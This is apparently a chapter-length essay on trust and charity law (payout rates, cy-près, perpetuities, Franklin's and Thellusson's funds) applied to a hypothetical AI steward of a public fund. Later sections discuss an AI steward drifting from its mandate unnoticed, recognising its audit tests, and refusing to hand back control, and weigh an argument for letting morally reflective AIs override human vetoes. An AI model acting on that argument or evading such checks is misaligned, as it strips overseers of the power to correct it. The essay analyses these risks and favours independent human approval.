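after *t* years, in today's money. Dividing by the population, which grows by a factor of (1 + n) each year, gives the value per person. This stays level when (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1 + n, and for small percentages that is roughly

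p = r − n

A fund that earns 4% a year and serves a population growing by 0.5% a year can therefore pay out about 3.5% a year indefinitely (more precisely, 3.4%). If it pays out 5%, its value shrinks by 1.2% a year, and after 50 years only 55% of the fund is left to serve a larger population.

A 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. That gives Sanders's figure of about $1,000 for each American, but only about $42 for each person alive. The table shows the $42 payment over 50 years, assuming the population grows 0.5% a year.

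| Yearly real return | Fund left after 50 years | Payment per person by then | Payout that keeps payments level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | $7 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 34% | $11 | 2.4% |
| 4% | 55% | $18 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 88% | $29 | 4.3% |
| 6% | 142% | $47 | 5.2% |
| 7% | 227% | $74 | 6.1% |

The result depends heavily on a return that nobody knows in advance. The *r* in the formula has to be the compound return. An average of past yearly returns can overstate it, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but ends with 25% less money. For a fund full of AI shares, the compound return could be far below the average.

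Paying less at the start also has a cost. At a 4% return, the sustainable payout would give each person alive $28 in the first year instead of $42. The higher payout would give people more each year for about 23 years and less after that. A 75-year-old would therefore be right to prefer the higher payout, and a newborn would probably be right to prefer the sustainable one.

### What endowments do

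Universities and charities have faced this choice for a long time, and the rules they follow mostly let trustees decide how fast to spend. English charities with a permanent endowment, a fund whose capital they must preserve, could once spend only what the law called income. Since the Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013, they can invest for total return, which combines income and capital growth, and decide how much of it to spend. The Ministry of Justice says they must balance current needs against the fund's long-term capital value, but gives no percentage.

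An American model act of 2006 likewise tells institutions to spend what is prudent, after considering inflation, expected returns and how long the fund should last. States can add a clause that presumes spending more than 7% in a year is imprudent. This limit is very loose, since a fund that earned 4% and paid out 7% every year would have 19% of its value left after 50 years. American private foundations, by contrast, must generally pay out at least 5% each year, which protects the living.

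Norway comes closest to the formula. Its politicians agreed in 2001 that the government should, over time, spend only the expected real return on its petroleum fund, which they estimated at 4% and lowered to 3% in 2017. The guideline protects the fund's total value but makes no allowance for population growth, so *n* is in effect zero. It also limits spending only as long as politicians follow it, and Alaska's politicians have repeatedly departed from the formula that sets their state's dividend.

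### How much should a future person count?

Keeping the value per person constant is one idea of fairness, but the law does not require it. An economist might instead apply a discount rate, which gives future payments less weight. At 1% a year, a dollar paid in 50 years counts for 61 cents today. At 3% it counts for 23 cents, and at zero it counts in full. No rule of impartiality sets the rate. The 4% in the *Howe* rule was only an estimate of fair income from an asset awaiting sale, so it is not a precedent for a discount rate.

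Staughton's remark about poor life tenants suggests it would be better to ask who will need the money more. If AI makes people in 2080 far richer than people today, a fund could reasonably pay out more now, above all to the poorest. But if AI removes most paid work and the gains go to a few owners, people in 2080 may depend on the fund much more than we do. A steward would have to act long before anyone could know which of these would happen.

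He also thought the bank could lean towards George because Georgina was only his niece and would have got nothing from his share if he had left a child. This reasoning does not justify giving less to unborn people on the grounds that they may never exist. Many people will almost certainly be alive in 2080, even though the birth of any particular person is uncertain.

Whoever forecasts the return will have much of the power over this decision. For the fund in the table, raising the forecast from 3% to 6% would lift the apparently sustainable payment from $20 a person to $44. An AI steward could make that change in good faith, and a government facing an election would gladly accept it. If the forecast proved too high, the steward could not recover the money from the people who had spent it. A forecast that is too low also does harm, because the fund cannot compensate people who died poor while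 it was growing. The founders should at least decide for themselves how much weight to give future people, and have someone independent of both the steward and the government set the forecast.

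## How can a trust's purpose be changed when it goes out of date?

Suppose Ruth leaves £200,000 in her will to buy coal every winter for poor households in her town, with Tom as trustee. Thirty years later, none of those households has a fireplace. Tom cannot spend the money as Ruth directed, and the law does not let him choose a new use himself. He has to ask a court or, in England, the charity regulator (the Charity Commission) to redirect the gift. The doctrine that allows this is called cy-près, a Norman French phrase that judges long took to mean "as near as possible".

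The court first checks that the purpose has failed, as this one plainly has. It then asks what Ruth was trying to do. If she wanted to keep poor people warm, her aim survives the end of coal fires. If she cared only about burning coal from the pit where her father worked, the court might find no wider aim, and under the traditional American rule the money would go to her heirs. Finally, the court picks a new purpose that fits what she meant, such as paying heating bills. A scholarship fund might do more good, but it would have little to do with keeping people warm.

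Tom can suggest a new purpose, the attorney general can suggest a different one, and Ruth's heirs can argue that the money is now theirs, but none of them makes the decision.

Cy-près applies only to charities. When a private trust fails, the property normally goes back to the settlor or the settlor's heirs. Under America's Uniform Trust Code, so does any money that a non-charitable purpose trust no longer needs, unless the trust document provides otherwise. An AI company that set up such a trust for the public could therefore profit if the trust failed, so the document should name another recipient from the start.

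### Changing how a trust is run

A court can change how Tom manages the money without changing its purpose. If Ruth told him to keep it at a bank that later closes, a judge can let him use another one. Lawyers call this deviation, and courts can use it for private trusts as well as charities. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court may change a management term if following it would be impracticable or wasteful, or would get in the way of running the trust. The instruction to buy Imperial Russian bonds in Solum's example was a management term, because the bonds were only a way to produce income.

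A trust's purpose is often hard to tell from its management terms, as the Barnes Foundation shows. Albert Barnes set up the foundation in 1922 as an art school in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, and filled it with paintings by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse. His rules required the paintings to stay exactly where he had hung them, barred the foundation from lending them, and limited the endowment to a narrow range of safe bonds. Barnes died in 1951, and by about 2000 the endowment had almost run out.

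In 2002 the Barnes Foundation's board asked a Pennsylvania court for permission to move the gallery from Merion to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board from five members to fifteen. Three wealthy charities had offered to help raise $150 million if the court agreed. In December 2004 Judge Stanley Ott allowed the move. He treated the location as a means to Barnes's educational purpose, and found that selling the foundation's other property would not raise enough to keep the gallery in Merion. The new building opened in 2012 and reproduces the old rooms.

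Barnes might have been appalled by the move, since he had disliked Philadelphia's art establishment and the exact arrangement of the pictures in their own building was arguably part of what he wanted to teach. The evidence that the move was necessary was also weaker than it looked, because donors had offered the rescue money on condition that the gallery moved. Earlier in 2004, Ott had complained that the attorney general's office had simply supported the board, even though it was the only party able to demand evidence about alternatives.

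### How badly must a purpose fail?

A court cannot redirect a charity's money merely because somebody has a better idea. How much more it needs depends on the law that applies:

| | Traditional rule | Uniform Trust Code, section 413 | Charities Act 2011 (England and Wales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a court may act | The purpose is impossible, impracticable or illegal | The same, or the purpose is wasteful | Also when others already meet the need, or the purpose is no longer a "suitable and effective" use of the money |
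| Wider charitable aim | The court has to find one | The law presumes one | Not needed if the purpose failed after the gift took effect |
| New purpose | As near as possible to the old one | Consistent with the donor's charitable purposes | The court weighs the spirit of the gift, closeness to the old purpose, and present usefulness |

Judges applied the traditional rule strictly. In 1873, for example, an English judge had to find a new use for money left to secure the release of people imprisoned for debt. He refused to spend it on a school for convicts' children, partly because the donors had shown no interest in education.

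States that adopt the American code copy section 413 with local changes. The Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* keeps the four grounds in the table, while New Hampshire Statutes' *Cy Pres* also covers purposes that have become obsolete, ineffective or prejudicial to the public interest. The law has been uneven elsewhere. *Cy Pres Doctrine*, a 2005 table of state laws, lists no statute or case for Alaska. The founders' choice of where to set up a global fund would therefore affect how easily its purpose could be changed.

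### Money to end slavery

The leading American case shows how far a court can stretch the traditional rule. Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861 and left a group of well-known abolitionists $10,000 for books, speeches and newspapers that would turn public opinion against slavery, and another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. While the judges were considering whether the gifts were valid, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

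Some of Jackson's heirs argued that he had wanted to free the slaves, who were now free, so the rest of the money belonged to the family. In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), the Massachusetts court disagreed, holding that Jackson had wanted to educate the public morally and to improve the lives of Black Americans, and that abolition had not completed either task. The judges relied on older English cases. After leprosy nearly died out in England, for example, a court turned a hospital for lepers into a general infirmary that gave lepers priority.

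The court sent the $10,000 to an association that ran schools for freed slaves in the South. The $2,000 went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped slavery. This was a generous reading, because paying for schools is quite different from campaigning against slavery. But the alternative was giving the money to relatives whom Jackson had deliberately passed over.

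But the judges refused to uphold a third gift, of $5,000, to win women the vote and equal legal rights. They held that a gift to change the law was not charitable.

### One rich county

The Buck Trust raised the opposite problem. Its trustees could still carry out its purpose, but they had far too much money for it. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left her estate to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. The estate was worth roughly $10 million, most of it stock in a small oil company. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3.65 billion. By the mid-1980s the trust had well over $300 million to spend in one of the richest counties in the United States.

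The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court in 1984 to let it spend some of the money in four neighbouring counties, where many more people were poor. It argued that Mrs Buck could not have foreseen such a sum. The county and the state attorney general opposed the change. After a trial of about six months, the judge ruled in 1986 that inefficient giving did not justify cy-près, because the trust could still help needy people in Marin. The San Francisco Foundation gave up its role, and a new foundation in Marin took over. Part of the income went to projects based in the county but meant to benefit people everywhere, including a research institute on ageing.

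An English court had been more flexible a century earlier. In 1643 Lady Campden left money to buy land that would bring in £10 a year, to support the poor of Kensington and apprentice poor boys. By 1881 the village had become a wealthy part of London and the income had passed £2,000. The judges let the charity pay for hospitals, schools and evening classes, and one of them warned that following the letter of her gift could defeat its spirit. But they kept the money in Kensington, so even they might have been reluctant to send Mrs Buck's money to Oakland.

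### Ninety years of saving

Britain's National Fund shows what can happen when nobody asks a court to act. In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner of Barings bank, anonymously gave £500,000 to a trust that was to grow until it could pay off the entire national debt, alone or with other money. The trustees could also pay off part of the debt early if a national emergency required it. Farrer hoped other rich people would add to the fund as they watched it grow. A few did, but donations stopped in the 1980s.

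In 1928 the fund was worth about 0.007% of the debt. By 2020 it had grown nearly a thousandfold, to £512 million, but the debt had grown to about £2 trillion, so the fund was still only 0.026% of it. At that rate, the fund would have needed roughly another 600 years to catch up with the debt. Economists on both sides agreed that the plan had been reasonable in 1928. The trusteeship passed from Barings to Barclays and then to a company called Zedra before the attorney general applied for a new scheme in 2018, according to Serle Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd*.

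In *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, Zacaroli (2022) had to choose between two schemes. The attorney general wanted to put the whole fund, by then about £600 million, towards the national debt immediately. Zedra wanted to spend it on charitable causes across the United Kingdom, and its barrister called the attorney general's plan "a futile, symbolic gesture". An economist calculated that the attorney general's plan would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to raise spending on each primary school pupil by £1.19.

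Zacaroli still chose paying off debt. He agreed that grants to charities could do a great deal of good, but the other two tests in the act, the spirit of the gift and closeness to the original purpose, both favoured repayment. Zedra appealed and lost in November 2023. Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, doubted some of Zacaroli's reasoning but accepted his conclusion. Lewison wrote that the question was which purposes were appropriate for this particular trust, not how best to use £600 million.

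### Too late, or too free with other people's wishes?

Critics of cy-près complain that courts act too late. No one benefited from the National Fund for 90 years, and judges had no reason to review it until someone applied. English trustees have a duty to seek a new purpose when a gift needs one. But a trustee that earns fees from a fund has little reason to end it quickly, and may be the only one paying attention. The high threshold adds to the delay, because a purpose can be nearly useless for decades before it becomes impossible.

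Defenders of the current threshold usually argue that a lower one would deter donors. The law firm Mills & Reeve concedes that the National Fund ruling may look like a missed opportunity, but argues that respecting donors' wishes may be worth more in the long run. I doubt that many donors consider charity law when deciding what to give, but the argument has some force for very large gifts, because those donors hire lawyers.

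Other critics think that courts override donors too readily, and the Barnes case is their best example. But the Massachusetts judges in Jackson's case argued that a court needs more freedom to adapt a charity than to adapt a private trust. The law lets a charity last for ever because the public has an interest in it, and no donor can foresee everything that will happen in that time. This argument justifies adapting a gift that no longer works, but it doesn't allow a court to change a working gift just to improve it.

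Lewison quoted an earlier judge who took both complaints seriously. The judge said that donors should not have to fear that courts will lightly override their wishes, but that a gift may achieve less than it could when circumstances change in ways the donor did not foresee. Parliament tried to deal with this by telling courts to consider how useful a purpose is now as well as what the donor wanted. Sanderson and co-authors think the National Fund decision was justified but reveals flaws in those reforms. The reforms require judges to consider whether a purpose is "effective", so it is odd that they led to a saving of £1.19 a pupil.

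### When trustees rewrite their own instructions

The sequel to Jackson's case bears more directly on an AI steward. Two of the nine trustees he had named declined to serve. Four of the other seven decided that no more than $5,000 should go to the schools and that the rest should pay for a campaign to win Black men the vote. They believed Jackson would have wanted this if he had been alive. One of the four, his brother Edmund, wrote in a letter that he did not think the court had any right to rule on the legacy.

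Chief Justice Chapman removed the four trustees in March 1869, in *Attorney General v. Garrison*. He held that they had to follow the court's order, and that he could not have approved their plan in any case, because it was political and therefore not charitable. He did not accuse them of dishonesty. The three trustees who were willing to pay the schools stayed.

The four trustees may well have been right about what Jackson would have wanted, since he was a lifelong campaigner who had left money for votes for women. They lost because trustees cannot decide that question themselves. They could propose a new use for the money while the court was drawing up its scheme, but after the court decided, they had to carry out the scheme or resign.

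Suppose a public fund's charter requires its AI steward to pay people who lose their jobs to AI. Twenty years later, most adults under 40 have never had a job to lose, so a steward that followed the charter literally would pay almost nobody. If it instead paid everyone without work, it might be doing what the founders would have wanted, but it would also be redirecting a vast amount of public money on its own authority.

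Under an arrangement modelled on cy-près, the steward would report the problem and propose a new purpose. A separate body would decide whether the old purpose had failed, what the founders had meant, and which new purpose fitted. It should hear a rival proposal from someone with their own analysts, as Zacaroli did. If the steward supplied all the evidence, the body would be in much the same position as Ott when the attorney general's office supported the board. If the body rejected the steward's proposal, the steward would have to continue under the old charter or hand over to a replacement.

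The founders could also avoid the National Fund's long wait by requiring a review every ten years, whether or not the steward asked for one. They might allow the purpose to be changed before it becomes impossible to carry out. Much of the case for requiring impossibility is that it reassures future donors, and a fund built from taxes has none. But a lower threshold would make it easier for a government to raid the fund, so the new purpose would still have to be close to the old one.

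The harder problem is a steward that changes its mandate without appearing to. Every trustee must interpret instructions. Tom can reasonably count a school trip to France as schooling, but not a pony. An AI steward would make thousands of such decisions, and a series of small, sensible readings could take the fund far from its charter without anybody applying to change it. An update to the model could do the same overnight. As a safeguard, the approving body could decide a few hundred sample cases at the start, including some that only just qualify. An auditor would put them to the steward after every update, and a change in its answers would trigger a formal application. The steward might recognise the test, so the auditor would also need to compare real payments from year to year.

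### The case for AIs that change their values

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for nearly the opposite. He thinks people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral questions carefully and change their values when they find better arguments. He writes about governing society as a whole and does not discuss trusts, but his argument counts against any rule that lets people overrule a wiser steward.

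It begins by observing that almost every past society did things we now consider monstrous, usually with little doubt at the time. It would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid this, so a fund that followed its founders' values for centuries would probably preserve some serious mistakes. Cy-près would offer limited protection, because a court starts from what the donor meant. The court can replace gifts of coal with help paying heating bills, but if Ruth had wanted to help only the families she considered respectable, it would look for a modern version of that restriction.

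Human approval might not help much either. People correct the errors they are least attached to, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones they most want to keep. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people ignore the suffering of wild animals without ever having considered it. If an AI steward advised a fund to spend heavily on reducing that suffering, the approving body would probably refuse. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He also doesn't think that keeping people in charge would preserve today's values, since values change greatly over long periods anyway. He argues that it would be better for values to change through careful thought than through whichever ones happen to spread.

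The Jackson litigation is good evidence for his view. Most people today would say that women and Black men should have had the vote in 1869. The trustees saw this at the time, but the judges refused to let the money go to either cause and removed the trustees who would have spent it well.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand nothing over until there is strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, hold stable preferences, and have managed smaller things well, such as a company. He says current systems aren't consistent enough. Before any full handover, he wants a period in which people make the important decisions in consultation with AI. A steward that proposes and a separate body that approves would suit that period well, so for now the two positions lead to much the same arrangement.

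They disagree about what should happen once the systems pass his tests. Chess results show that Carlsen is the better player, but no comparable result would show that a steward is right when it says a fund's purpose is morally mistaken. From outside, a real moral discovery could look just like a flaw in training or a developer's influence, and the system would argue persuasively in all three cases. Bentham's Bulldog would survey philosophers and build benchmarks to find out whether a system reasons well. These tests would be most convincing where people already agree on the answers and least convincing where the system wanted to do something that nearly everyone opposed, which is where he thinks the veto does the most harm.

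His partial answer is to require leading AI systems from several companies to agree before they act. This is a form of separate approval, and it would catch a bias that only one company had built in. It would help less with a mistake that all the systems had learned from similar training data.

He also suggests that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back control. Here he concedes much to trust law, since some other body would keep the final say. However, taking back control would not recover money the steward had already spent, and a steward whose values can change may also change its mind about giving up control. The process would have to work without the steward's cooperation, so people would need to control the accounts and the computers.

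In response to worries about permanence, Bentham's Bulldog argues that leaving power with people can also do lasting harm. The Buck Trust somewhat supports this, since Mrs Buck's money stayed in Marin and poor families in Oakland had no second chance to ask for it. But a body can accept a proposal at the next review after rejecting it, while it cannot reverse an approval that empties the fund. His argument that AI systems must decide faster than people can follow is weak here, because a fund's purpose rarely needs to change that quickly.

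The strongest objection to applying Bentham's Bulldog's view to a trust is that the money belongs to someone else. Even if Tom is right that the rent from Maya's flat would do more good spent on malaria nets, he may not spend it that way, because it is Maya's. Bentham's Bulldog cares most about the resources of distant space, which nobody owns yet, and would happily leave people in control of those nearby. A collective fund is a nearby resource, and people may have arranged their lives around its payments.

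Its founders could still let moral reflection guide some of the spending by setting aside a small share for a steward to spend on the causes it judged most important. The steward could then choose new causes without a change to its mandate. The founders would need to define the share's purpose more tightly than "benevolence and liberality", the words that made the bishop's trust fail in *Morice*, and someone would need the power to stop an unlawful payment. Even one per cent of a $7 trillion fund would be $70 billion. If the steward's choices still looked wise after twenty years, the approving body would have much better evidence than any philosophy exam could give that the steward could be trusted with more.

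## Why does the law limit control by the dead, and would AI weaken those limits?

Cy-près does not apply to private trusts, which some settlors have used to direct their families for as long as the law allowed. Lawyers call this dead-hand control, because the wishes of someone who has died control the property. English judges responded with the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a settlor can leave ownership of property undecided. Most American states have since loosened or dropped the rule. AI might remove some of the practical difficulties that used to weaken old wishes even where the law did not.

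### A gift that passes and a gift that fails

The rule began with a dispute between two sons of the Earl of Arundel. The earl's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapable. The earl arranged for some land to go to his second son, Henry, but to pass to a younger son, Charles, if Thomas died childless and Henry inherited the main estate. Thomas died childless in 1677, and Henry tried to keep both the land and the estate. In the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), Lord Nottingham, the Lord Chancellor, ruled for Charles because the land's ownership would be uncertain only for as long as Thomas lived.

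Judges took another century and a half to settle how much uncertainty to allow. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Krier and Dukeminier, 2003) explains the judges' reasoning. The head of a landed family could judge the relatives he knew, including a son who might gamble the estate away, but he knew nothing about people not yet born. The courts therefore let his decisions stand during the lives of the relatives he knew. They later added time for the next generation to grow up, which made the final limit the lifetime of somebody alive when the gift took effect (a "life in being") plus 21 years.

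Suppose Ruth has a daughter, Nina, who has no children yet, and Ruth's will leaves the flat to one of Nina's future children. The wording decides whether the gift is valid:

- "To the first of Nina's children to reach 21" passes. Any child of Nina's will be born before she dies, so the child will either reach 21 within 21 years of her death or never reach it.
- "To the first of Nina's children to become a doctor" fails. Nina might die leaving a two-year-old who qualifies at 25, which would be two years too late.

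The second gift was void from the start under the old rule, even if Nina later had a daughter who qualified while Nina was alive. The Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, official notes on the current English statute, uses much the same two examples.

Lawyers came to hate the rule because an unlikely possibility could void a gift. Courts struck down gifts to the grandchildren of people in their seventies because a 70-year-old might, in theory, have another baby. In 2000 the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Rule against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* recommended abolishing the rule because it defeated reasonable family gifts. England had already softened it in 1964 by letting courts wait and see what actually happened. Under that change, Ruth's gift to a doctor would fail only if no child of Nina's qualified in time.

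### Thellusson's fortune

The rule limited how long ownership could stay undecided, but a settlor could still let money pile up in the meantime. Peter Thellusson, an English merchant, died in 1797 leaving more than £600,000 and land that brought in about £5,000 a year. His will required the trustees to reinvest all the income until the last of a group of descendants alive at his death had died, and then to divide the fund among the remaining descendants. People estimated that the fund would by then exceed £14 million. His own children would receive none of it.

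The family challenged the will in *Thellusson v Woodford*. They lost in 1799 and in the House of Lords in 1805, because Thellusson had kept within lives in being. Parliament had meanwhile passed the Accumulations Act 1800, which let a settlor save up income for one of four periods: the settlor's own life, the 21 years after the settlor's death, or either of two periods that lasted until certain children came of age. According to the Ministry of Justice, people had feared that such private fortunes could compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the Crown.

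The act came too late to affect the Thellusson trust. The waiting period ended in 1856, and the heirs then fought over which of them should inherit. Legal costs and poor management had consumed so much that the winners received little more than the original fortune. Much of the danger that alarmed Parliament depended on a trust running smoothly for 60 years, which trusts then rarely did.

### Franklin's two cities

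Benjamin Franklin tried something similar for the public. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He expected each fund to grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He predicted that this would grow to £4,061,000. According to *The Last Page*, he wanted £1,061,000 of that to go to the city and £3 million to the state.

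At the exchange rate of Franklin's day, that was roughly $18 million for each city. Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site, reports that in 1990 Boston had about $4.5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million. Inflation had also made each dollar worth far less than in Franklin's day.

Part of the trouble was that apprenticeships died out, so the funds lost the borrowers Franklin had in mind. Management also mattered. BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017) says that Boston's fund was three times the size of Philadelphia's in 1890 and five times by about 1940, which a Boston banker attributed to "keeping the politicians out." Philadelphia's fund then caught up somewhat. It had grown by only about 3.2% a year up to 1907, when it held $172,350. The city gave most of that to the Franklin Institute, now a science museum. The remaining $39,274 would have needed to grow by about 4.8%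 a year before inflation to reach $2 million by 1990, which is very close to the rate Franklin assumed.

The money did the most good after living people had departed from Franklin's terms. Boston's managers used some of it to help found a trade school. Mental Floss reports that between 1960 and 1990 they also lent to more than 7,000 medical students, although Franklin's will had specified tradesmen. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) put Philadelphia's part at about $520,000, which matches the city's share under Franklin's formula. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* says the museum later received another $850,000. In Boston, the trade school and the state attorney general went to court over the money. Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died* says the school won all of it in 1994, although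 Franklin had meant about three quarters for the state.

Unlike most founders of permanent funds, Franklin set a date on which his control would end and the people then living could spend the money as they liked.

### 125 years, or for ever

English law now fixes the perpetuity period at 125 years for most trusts that take effect from 6 April 2010 (*Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*). Krier and Dukeminier say reformers chose 125 years because it was probably the longest period a lawyer could get under the old rule, by tying a trust to the lives of a monarch's many descendants.

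This limit would be an obstacle for a Windfall Trust set up as a private English trust. If the founders signed the deed in December 2026, nobody born after December 2151 could have a share in the capital. Using everyone alive as the lives in being under the old rule would not have gained them much time. An English judge rejected such a clause in 1901 because nobody could tell when the last of those people had died.

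The 2009 act also abolished most limits on saving up income. A private trust may now save its income for the whole 125 years, so Thellusson's plan would be lawful again. Charities still face a limit, usually 21 years, unless a court or the Charity Commission allows longer, so a new English charity that wanted to copy Franklin would need permission.

Otherwise charities may last for ever. The technical reason is that the rule concerns how long people must wait to find out who is entitled to property. A gift to relieve poverty takes effect at once, so nobody has to wait. The act also exempts a later transfer from one charity to another. The broader reason, which the judges gave in Jackson's case, is that the public has an interest in charities. The few non-charitable purpose trusts that English law allows, such as those for looking after graves, are valid only for a limited time, according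 to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes*.

For a collective fund, the 21-year limit on saving income may be the more useful of the charity rules, because a permanent fund that has to spend its income cannot keep postponing benefits to people alive now.

### The American retreat

Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin already allowed perpetual trusts before 1986, but hardly anyone wanted one. In 1986 Congress closed a loophole by taxing family wealth each time it passed to a new generation. It exempted the first $1 million that each person put in trust and did not limit how long an exempt trust could last. A rich family could now keep this money free of the tax indefinitely by using a state that allowed perpetual trusts.

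Banks and lawyers in other states did not want to lose the business. Krier and Dukeminier counted at least 17 more states that had allowed perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts by 2003. Florida chose 360 years and Wyoming 1,000. A law professor in Florida told them he was "quite certain" that his state had picked its number arbitrarily. They blame these long limits partly on an earlier reform that had replaced lives in being with a flat 90 years, because once the rule was only a number, few people remembered its purpose and legislators felt free to raise it.

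In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated how much trust money moved to states that had abolished the rule against perpetuities. Using banks' and trust companies' annual reports to federal regulators, they compared changes in trust assets in those states with changes in states that had kept the rule. Abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, which implied that roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003. States that abolished the rule but taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere saw no noticeable gain.

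The comparison with other states makes this good evidence that abolition itself attracted the money, though the reports leave out trusts managed by private individuals. More recent totals are much larger but harder to interpret. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* cites more than $367 billion in South Dakota trusts at the end of 2020, but that includes money that would have been there anyway.

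The finding about taxes suggests that most of these families wanted to save money and had little wish to rule their descendants. That is mildly reassuring, because demand for eternal control may be small. The finding also shows how easily founders can avoid a limit, since a company that disliked England's 125-year limit could set up its fund in South Dakota.

### Should the dead have a say?

Krier and Dukeminier think the best argument for a time limit is that old trusts become a burden as circumstances change. If a couple has two children, each of whom has two children, and so on every 25 years, the family trust has 16 beneficiaries after a century and 256 after two. Fees mount up, the law changes, and American courts are reluctant to rewrite the terms. But good drafting can prevent much of this, for example by letting each generation redirect its share. The Canadian province of Manitoba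 abolished its time limit in 1983 and gave judges a broad power to change trusts instead. This is more precise than a deadline, but it requires someone to pay for a lawsuit.

The argument about concentrated wealth is weaker than it looks, at least for families. If $1.1 million were invested in American shares and grew at their twentieth-century rate, it would become over $200 million in a hundred years, or about $10 million after inflation. Split among 16 people, that would be too little to threaten the government. The Rockefellers and Du Ponts stayed rich for generations despite the rule, and Krier and Dukeminier argue that only taxes can break up dynasties. The argument is stronger for a fund with $7 trillion in voting shares. Its beneficiaries might be the whole public, but whoever wrote its instructions would have power over much of the economy long after leaving office.

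The third argument is that limits protect the next generation's freedom. If one generation ties up everything it owns, the next can use that wealth only as its ancestors wished. Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth "belongs always to the living generation". The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) treats this as the most significant modern reason for a limit, and the older worries about landed power and badly used assets as mostly lapsed.

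Defenders of the settlor's liberty reply that Ruth could have spent the money on herself, so her descendants have little reason to complain that she attached conditions. Some heirs also prefer a trust because it protects them from creditors, a divorce or their own bad habits. The law professors Adam Hirsch and William Wang add that each generation now creates wealth of its own, so tying up inherited property restricts people less than it did when land was the main form of wealth and later generations had little else to control.

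This last reply depends on people being able to earn. It was persuasive in the 1990s, but the proposals for sharing AI wealth are motivated by the fear that many will be unable to earn. If most income came from owning AI companies rather than from working, existing wealth and the conditions attached to it would matter about as much as land did in 1682. The settlor's liberty also matters less in a fund built from taxes, because its founders are giving away other people's money.

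### A trustee that remembers Ruth

Even where the law let old wishes stand, they used to lose force because people had to interpret them. Trustees died, and their successors had never met the settlor but knew the beneficiaries and often sympathised with them. The managers of Franklin's fund in Boston, for example, decided that a medical student was near enough to a tradesman.

Murphy and Hirsch's 2025 plan could change this, because the AI system directing their trustee company would be trained on the settlor's own words so that her views could guide the trust after her death. Suppose Ruth spent months telling such a system about her family, her quarrels and her reasons for every gift. In 2090 a great-great-grandson asks for £50,000 to open a restaurant. A human trustee would read a 12-page document, find nothing about restaurants and use his own judgement. The system might draw on Ruth's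 account of a loan she made to a cousin for a café in 1994, which was never repaid and which she brought up every year.

Such a system would answer part of the old judges' objection. They limited Ruth's control because she could not know people who were not yet born, but her system could interview each of them and handle changes she could not have foreseen in a written document. The great-great-grandson may be worse off, however, because he would lose the sympathetic trustee who had never heard about the café. AI therefore weakens the argument for limits based on changed circumstances but strengthens the argument based on freedom.

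It is also doubtful that the answers would be Ruth's. While she was alive, she could test the system by answering several hundred new questions herself and comparing its answers with hers, but that would test it only on the questions of her own time. By 2090 it would have to answer for her on things she had never heard of, and its answers would come partly from her recordings and partly from whatever its developer had trained it on. Two systems given the same recordings might give different answers. And if Ruth had lived to see 2090, she would probably have changed her mind about many things, perhaps including the café.

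A court could sensibly treat the system's answers as it would old letters, as evidence of what Ruth wanted. That evidence would be strong on matters she had discussed and weak on everything else. If the system had the power to decide, its guesses about her wishes would become binding.

### Goals that never wear out

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take the idea much further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They do not say that such institutions are likely.

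They argue that digital error correction can preserve information almost perfectly and that copies in many places protect it from accidents. An institution could store whole AI systems that apply its founders' values to new cases, and these would be far more informative than a written charter. It could then give every job to AI systems, so it would never have to rely on human staff with their own ambitions. Giving AI systems every job assumes that researchers learn to give them the goals they intend, which researchers cannot yet do reliably.

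The systems might still drift as they learned. The institution could keep resetting them to a tested state, or wake an untouched copy of the original for important decisions. It could also ask many copies and take a vote. If five copies each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that a majority would be wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Voting removes random errors like these, but not a flaw that all the copies share. A very cautious institution could go further and stop its systems from considering any argument that might change their values. The systems that Bentham's Bulldog wants to put in charge would consider such arguments.

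A collective fund would fall short at the last step, defence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could last millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. A fund has no army, and as the law professor Susan French observed of ordinary trusts, the living can always change the laws that give the dead their power. A legislature could still rewrite an AI steward's instructions, however faithfully the steward had preserved them.

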